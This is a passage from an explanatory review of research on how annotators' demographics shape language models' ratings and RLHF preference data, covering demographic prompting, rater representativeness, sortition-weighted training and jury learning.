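When the prompt named no group, all the base models, which only predict text, gave ratings closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Most of the instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, did the same. The average gap in similarity between white and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one point. Overall, the models were also closest to college-educated annotators, while the gaps between men and women were below 0.01.

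When a group has few ratings per text, its distribution of ratings is patchier and harder to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the number of annotators, the gaps between groups shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-tuned models and most base models.

Results outside POPQUORN are less consistent. Alipour and colleagues compared models with annotators in five datasets of offensive or hateful language, and most demographic differences disappeared or reversed from one dataset to another. They report that only the gap between Black and white annotators recurred in all five. In four of the datasets, only 4% to 13% of annotators were Black, so their averages were noisier than those of white annotators. But noise probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared in the fifth dataset, where about a third of the annotators were Black. And in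 one dataset the models matched Hispanic annotators slightly better than white ones, although only 6.5% of the annotators were Hispanic.

Alipour and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would choose the same label as a given annotator. Gender, ethnicity and the source dataset predicted this poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015. (Pseudo-R² is a rough counterpart of explained variance for yes-or-no outcomes.) It rose to 0.213 when they added how difficult the text was, how easily the annotator took offence, how far the annotator agreed with others in the same group, and the label itself. This overstates the advantage of the added factors, because the researchers calculated them from the same labels they used to measure agreement with the model. A model that tends to give typical answers will agree more often with annotators who do too.

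### Naming the group

If models match some groups better by default, one could try to correct this with demographic prompting, which means asking a model to judge a text as a member of a named group would. Hu and Collier tried this on 21 questions from a US election survey. One of the best models they tested captured about 81% of the variance that a regression on the same traits could explain. But the model often captured none of it where the regression explained less than 10%, and demographics explain well under 10% of the variance in POPQUORN's ratings.

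Sun and colleagues named demographic groups in prompts that asked models to predict POPQUORN ratings, and the results were inconsistent. Naming Black people improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Black annotators' offensiveness ratings and made no difference to GPT-4's, but it made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings.

Schäfer and colleagues also gave models irrelevant details about the imaginary annotator, such as a zodiac sign and a house number. Some of these details changed the ratings more than demographics did, especially for offensiveness, so a change in ratings does not prove that a model has learned anything about a demographic group. The changes followed no consistent pattern across the irrelevant details, so the researchers still consider the demographic effects more systematic.

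Occhipinti and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that naming an annotator's group can make a model's predictions worse. On average, it brought base models' predictions closer to every group's ratings. It made almost no average difference for instruction-tuned models, but their predictions got worse for some groups. On offensiveness, naming the annotator as Black reduced the similarity to Black annotators' ratings by 0.074. The reduction was 0.035 each for women and Asian annotators, and 0.087 for Black women.

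The next table compares each group's actual offensiveness ratings with the effect of naming the group. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 equals 0.2 points on the original five-point scale.

| Group | Group's average minus everyone's average | Change in instruction-tuned models' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
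| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators in this sample gave higher ratings, but naming this group raised the models' ratings by about 1.5 times the actual difference. Women's ratings showed almost no difference, but naming women also raised the models' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models follow a stereotype of who takes offence.

Exaggeration alone would not have made the match worse. A model that started at the average human rating would have been 0.052 below Black annotators' average, and a rise of 0.080 would have put it 0.028 above. The starting point also matters, because the instruction-tuned models tended to move up and away from the human ratings, so even a shift in the right direction could make the match worse. On politeness, the models started too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, and naming almost any group improved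 the match by raising their ratings, but only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

More detailed profiles don't seem to solve the problem. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available traits on five small open models, and the full profile was never the best. On POPQUORN's politeness task, four of the five models did best with no profile. On offensiveness, race was the only trait that sometimes helped. The comparison is somewhat unfair to full profiles, because five traits form ten pairs and ten triples but only one complete set, so the smaller combinations have more chances to score best by luck.

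Larger models may not benefit more from naming a group either. Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger models matched annotators better overall, but a model's size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much naming a group improved its match. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models could behave differently.

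## From labels to feedback: whose preferences count

Pei and Jurgens conclude that the people who label a dataset decide whose views a model trained on it will capture, and they mention efforts to align language models with human values as a reason to care. But POPQUORN's annotators rated comments and emails that people had written. They never chose between a chatbot's replies. Applying the findings to human feedback takes four further claims:

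1. Demographic groups also differ when they rate a model's replies.
2. Training passes the differences on to the model.
3. The people who give feedback are not representative of the public.
4. Their ratings express real preferences.

### How groups rate model replies

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts. The ratings covered toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and "emotional awareness", meaning how well the model recognises and considers the user's feelings. The replies came from a model without safety filters, so some were hostile.

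This regression, unlike the original POPQUORN one, gave each participant a baseline, and some group differences were still statistically significant. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated it about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages are probably changes in the odds of giving a higher rating, which is what this kind of regression estimates. For example, if half of white participants rated a reply at least 4 out of 5 for emotional awareness, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did.

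Groups can also differ in how they rate model replies, but POPQUORN is a poor guide to which groups will differ on what. Men and women in POPQUORN gave similar offensiveness ratings, whereas gender was the only trait that significantly affected toxicity ratings in Ali and colleagues' study. People in the same group also disagreed widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group the study compared.

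### From ratings to model behaviour

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white participants with Black participants. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards the preferred replies without training a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Women's feedback produced less toxic models than men's. Feedback from liberals produced models with higher scores for emotional awareness than feedback from conservatives, as did feedback from white participants compared with feedback from Black participants. The differences ranged from 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

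Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. This may be because generous raters approve of replies that a stricter judge would mark down. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, so only Black users' own ratings of the trained models could show whether they would find these models less emotionally aware.

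The significance tests also have a weakness similar to POPQUORN's. Ali and colleagues pooled results from seven models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. Agreement among the models shows that these ratings have a repeatable effect, but not that ratings from other women or Black participants would have the same effect. Training models on random halves of the participants would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

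How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The next table shows how much training reduced each model's toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each reply | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One person's rating for each reply | 14.6 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

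Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote reduced toxicity by a further 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement is a useful signal. But averaging did almost as well, even though it also reduces each reply's ratings to one number. Majority voting may do worse because it discards how strongly people felt, rather than because it ignores the minority. Training only on replies with full agreement did poorly partly because participants disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 replies, which left only about 260.

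### Who gives the feedback

Whether raters need to be representative depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases that the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public.

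The 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, were hired to apply the developers' standards. The researchers favoured applicants who agreed with them on at least 75% of test items, and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The contractors were not a cross-section of the public. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree.

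In the same year, Anthropic instead let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers all lived in the United States, 68% were white, and more than 70% had a degree. Their backgrounds could affect the result more because nobody had selected them for agreeing with the researchers.

Developers have since disclosed much less. Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families up to August 2025 and found no further information about how OpenAI selected its raters after InstructGPT. Anthropic said only that it hired data workers through outside platforms. Google said that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" projects, but did not say whether these included preference data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed disclosure standards. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*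 (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's public reports and concluded that outsiders still could not tell from current disclosures whose values deployed models reflect. There is therefore good evidence that the early teams of raters were unrepresentative, but outsiders cannot check whether current teams are.

Developers also increasingly rely on AI feedback, in which a language model compares the replies. In Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model applies them. In its documents for Claude 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic still described paying people to choose between replies. But AI feedback gives more influence to whoever writes the principles, and Chalkidis found that companies often left unclear who had chosen their models' objectives.

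The public has occasionally had a part in this. For a project called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Chalkidis thinks the project probably led to a principle on disability rights in Claude 3's constitution.

Even when the public chooses a principle, a model has to interpret it. Coyne points out that a model deciding whether a reply is "harmful" relies on meanings and intuitions from its training text. On POPQUORN, most models' ratings were closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators, so AI feedback could bring back an imbalance that a representative group of rule-writers had avoided.

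AI feedback also involves choices between values. *Helpful or Safe?* examined 500 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Two general-purpose reward models matched about 73% and 75% of the labels, but a scorer trained on safety judgements matched 45%. The labels seem to favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety, although no human rater made that choice.

### Do the ratings express real preferences?

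Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in two feedback datasets. One was PRISM, which contains people's conversations with language models, their ratings of the replies, and their demographics. Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues (2024) created it to study disagreement between people and cultures on value-laden and controversial topics (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). One PRISM participant saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

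In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, also out of 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Averaging largely cancels out random inconsistency, but not a systematic difference like this one. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

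This doesn't prove that the remaining ratings were more genuine. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators simply because they are strict. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models, and accept that ratings are more reliable when one reply is clearly better than another.

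Demographics explained almost none of the inconsistency. A more representative group of raters would therefore be no more consistent, and inconsistency is unlikely to be the main cause of differences between groups. But consistent raters may still interpret the question differently. One person may call a reply helpful because it is informative, and another because it is comforting. If groups differ in what they take "helpful" to mean, clearer instructions might narrow the gap in their ratings.

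Raters' working conditions may matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress during labelling shifts raters' preferences, but they have not tested this.

### Being in the sample and having weight in the result

Recruiting people from a group does not determine how much influence they will have. The race coefficients from POPQUORN's original offensiveness regression illustrate this, although none of the differences remained significant in the later refit. The next table compares the average ratings that different pools would give with the average from an all-Asian pool.

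| Pool | Difference in average rating |
| --- | --- |
| All white | −0.104 |
| 79% white, 13% Black, 8% Asian | −0.058 |
| Equal weight for white, Black and Asian annotators | +0.027 |
| Equal weight for white, Black, Asian and Hispanic annotators | −0.081 |

The mixed pool in the second row has roughly the same proportions of white, Black and Asian annotators as the offensiveness task. Replacing an all-white pool with this one raises the average by less than 0.05 points, while giving the three groups equal weight raises it by 0.13. Adding Hispanic annotators as a fourth equal group reverses most of that increase, but the Hispanic coefficient seems to be based on about five people. Equal weighting gives small groups more influence, but it also increases the effect of errors in the estimates for those groups.

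Under a majority vote, a group can take part without changing the label. Suppose that all Black annotators, 13% of the pool, find a comment offensive, and 40% of the others agree. The total is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.40, or about 48%, so the label is "not offensive", as it would be without any Black annotators. Averaging the votes instead would give a score of 48% with Black annotators and 40% without them.

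Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they simulated offensive-language labelling in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Unrepresentative annotator pools barely affected a model's accuracy but made its probabilities less reliable. They propose duplicating labels from underrepresented groups until each group's share of the labels matches its share of the population, which corrects the groups' weights but adds no new opinions.

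Pei and Jurgens advise researchers to use a "demographically balanced pool", which could mean that each group matches its share of the population or that all groups have equal weight. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Building reliable AI models requires understanding the people behind the datasets* (2023) quotes them giving different reasons for caring about the pool. Pei worries that a system may fail to represent "the average viewpoint" if its annotators come from only one part of the population. Jurgens warns that even with a representative sample, "we continue marginalizing certain groups of people" unless researchers also account for how people differ. A proportional sample addresses Pei's concern but not Jurgens's, because a small group can still be outvoted on every label.

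### Choosing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to 1,394 PRISM participants, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age set to match American adults. An algorithm then designed a lottery over 145-person panels that met the quotas. It made the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

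The researchers drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' preferences. For a second model, they kept everyone's preferences but weighted each person by their chance of selection. This model minimises

loss = (1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ

where k is the panel size, πᵢ is person *i*'s chance of selection, and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that person's choices. Using an average for each person means that someone who made more comparisons does not get more influence. The formula gives the same loss that one would get by averaging over all the panels that the lottery might draw.

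To test the models, Sana and colleagues wrote questions based on the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and had GPT-5.2 rank the answers. The panel's model beat the model trained on the full, unweighted pool in 61.8% of comparisons. The reweighted model beat it in only 52.0%, where 50% would mean no difference.

The difference between these results is a reason to doubt that representativeness explains the panel's success, because reweighting reproduces the panel's training objective on average and should have helped about as much. This particular panel may have been lucky, or training repeatedly on a smaller dataset may have helped. When the researchers shortened the training to test the second possibility, the ranking stayed the same but the gaps shrank a little. The small gain from reweighting also has two possible causes, because the method gave each person equal influence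 before applying the demographic weights, whereas the full-pool model counted every comparison equally.

The panel nominally represented Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. An AI judge, rather than the public, decided which answers best fitted the principles.

A representative panel is also limited to choosing from the replies it sees. Ali and colleagues cite the research behind the Community Alignment dataset (2025), which compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied much less among the models than among the people. If all the replies reflect similar values, raters with other values cannot express them through their choices.

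### How much weight each group should have

The case for proportional weight is strongest when developers want to know what the public thinks. Coyne adds that a random, representative group could have some authority to settle disputed cases, like a small legislature. The main objection is that a minority may be outvoted even when it has the most at stake, such as when a comment attacks its members.

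That objection supports giving extra weight to the people a text targets. As Coyne notes, they may recognise a harm that outsiders miss. In that case, a wide range of raters can matter more than exact proportions. But members of a group disagree, and a few annotators cannot speak for all of them. Someone also has to decide whom a text targets, which is difficult when it targets several groups or none in particular.

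Modelling each annotator separately avoids treating a group as if it had one opinion. In jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, a model predicts every annotator's label, and the developer chooses which people or groups determine the result and in what proportions. This fits the evidence from POPQUORN, where stable differences between individuals were much larger than those between groups. But the method needs enough ratings from each person, and Ghafouri and colleagues object that there may be no stable preferences to model. The developer must also recruit the jurors, because telling a language model to answer as a member of a group often makes its predictions worse.

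Expert or written standards are easier to apply consistently, and outsiders can inspect them if the developer publishes them. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles from a small group may exclude other people's values. Coyne warns that a company might advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for harm its model causes.

Coyne recommends using different procedures for different parts of the task. For example, experts could judge whether a medical answer is accurate, while a representative sample judges whether its tone is offensive. But the model still has to produce a single reply, so somebody must decide how much each judgement counts when the two conflict.
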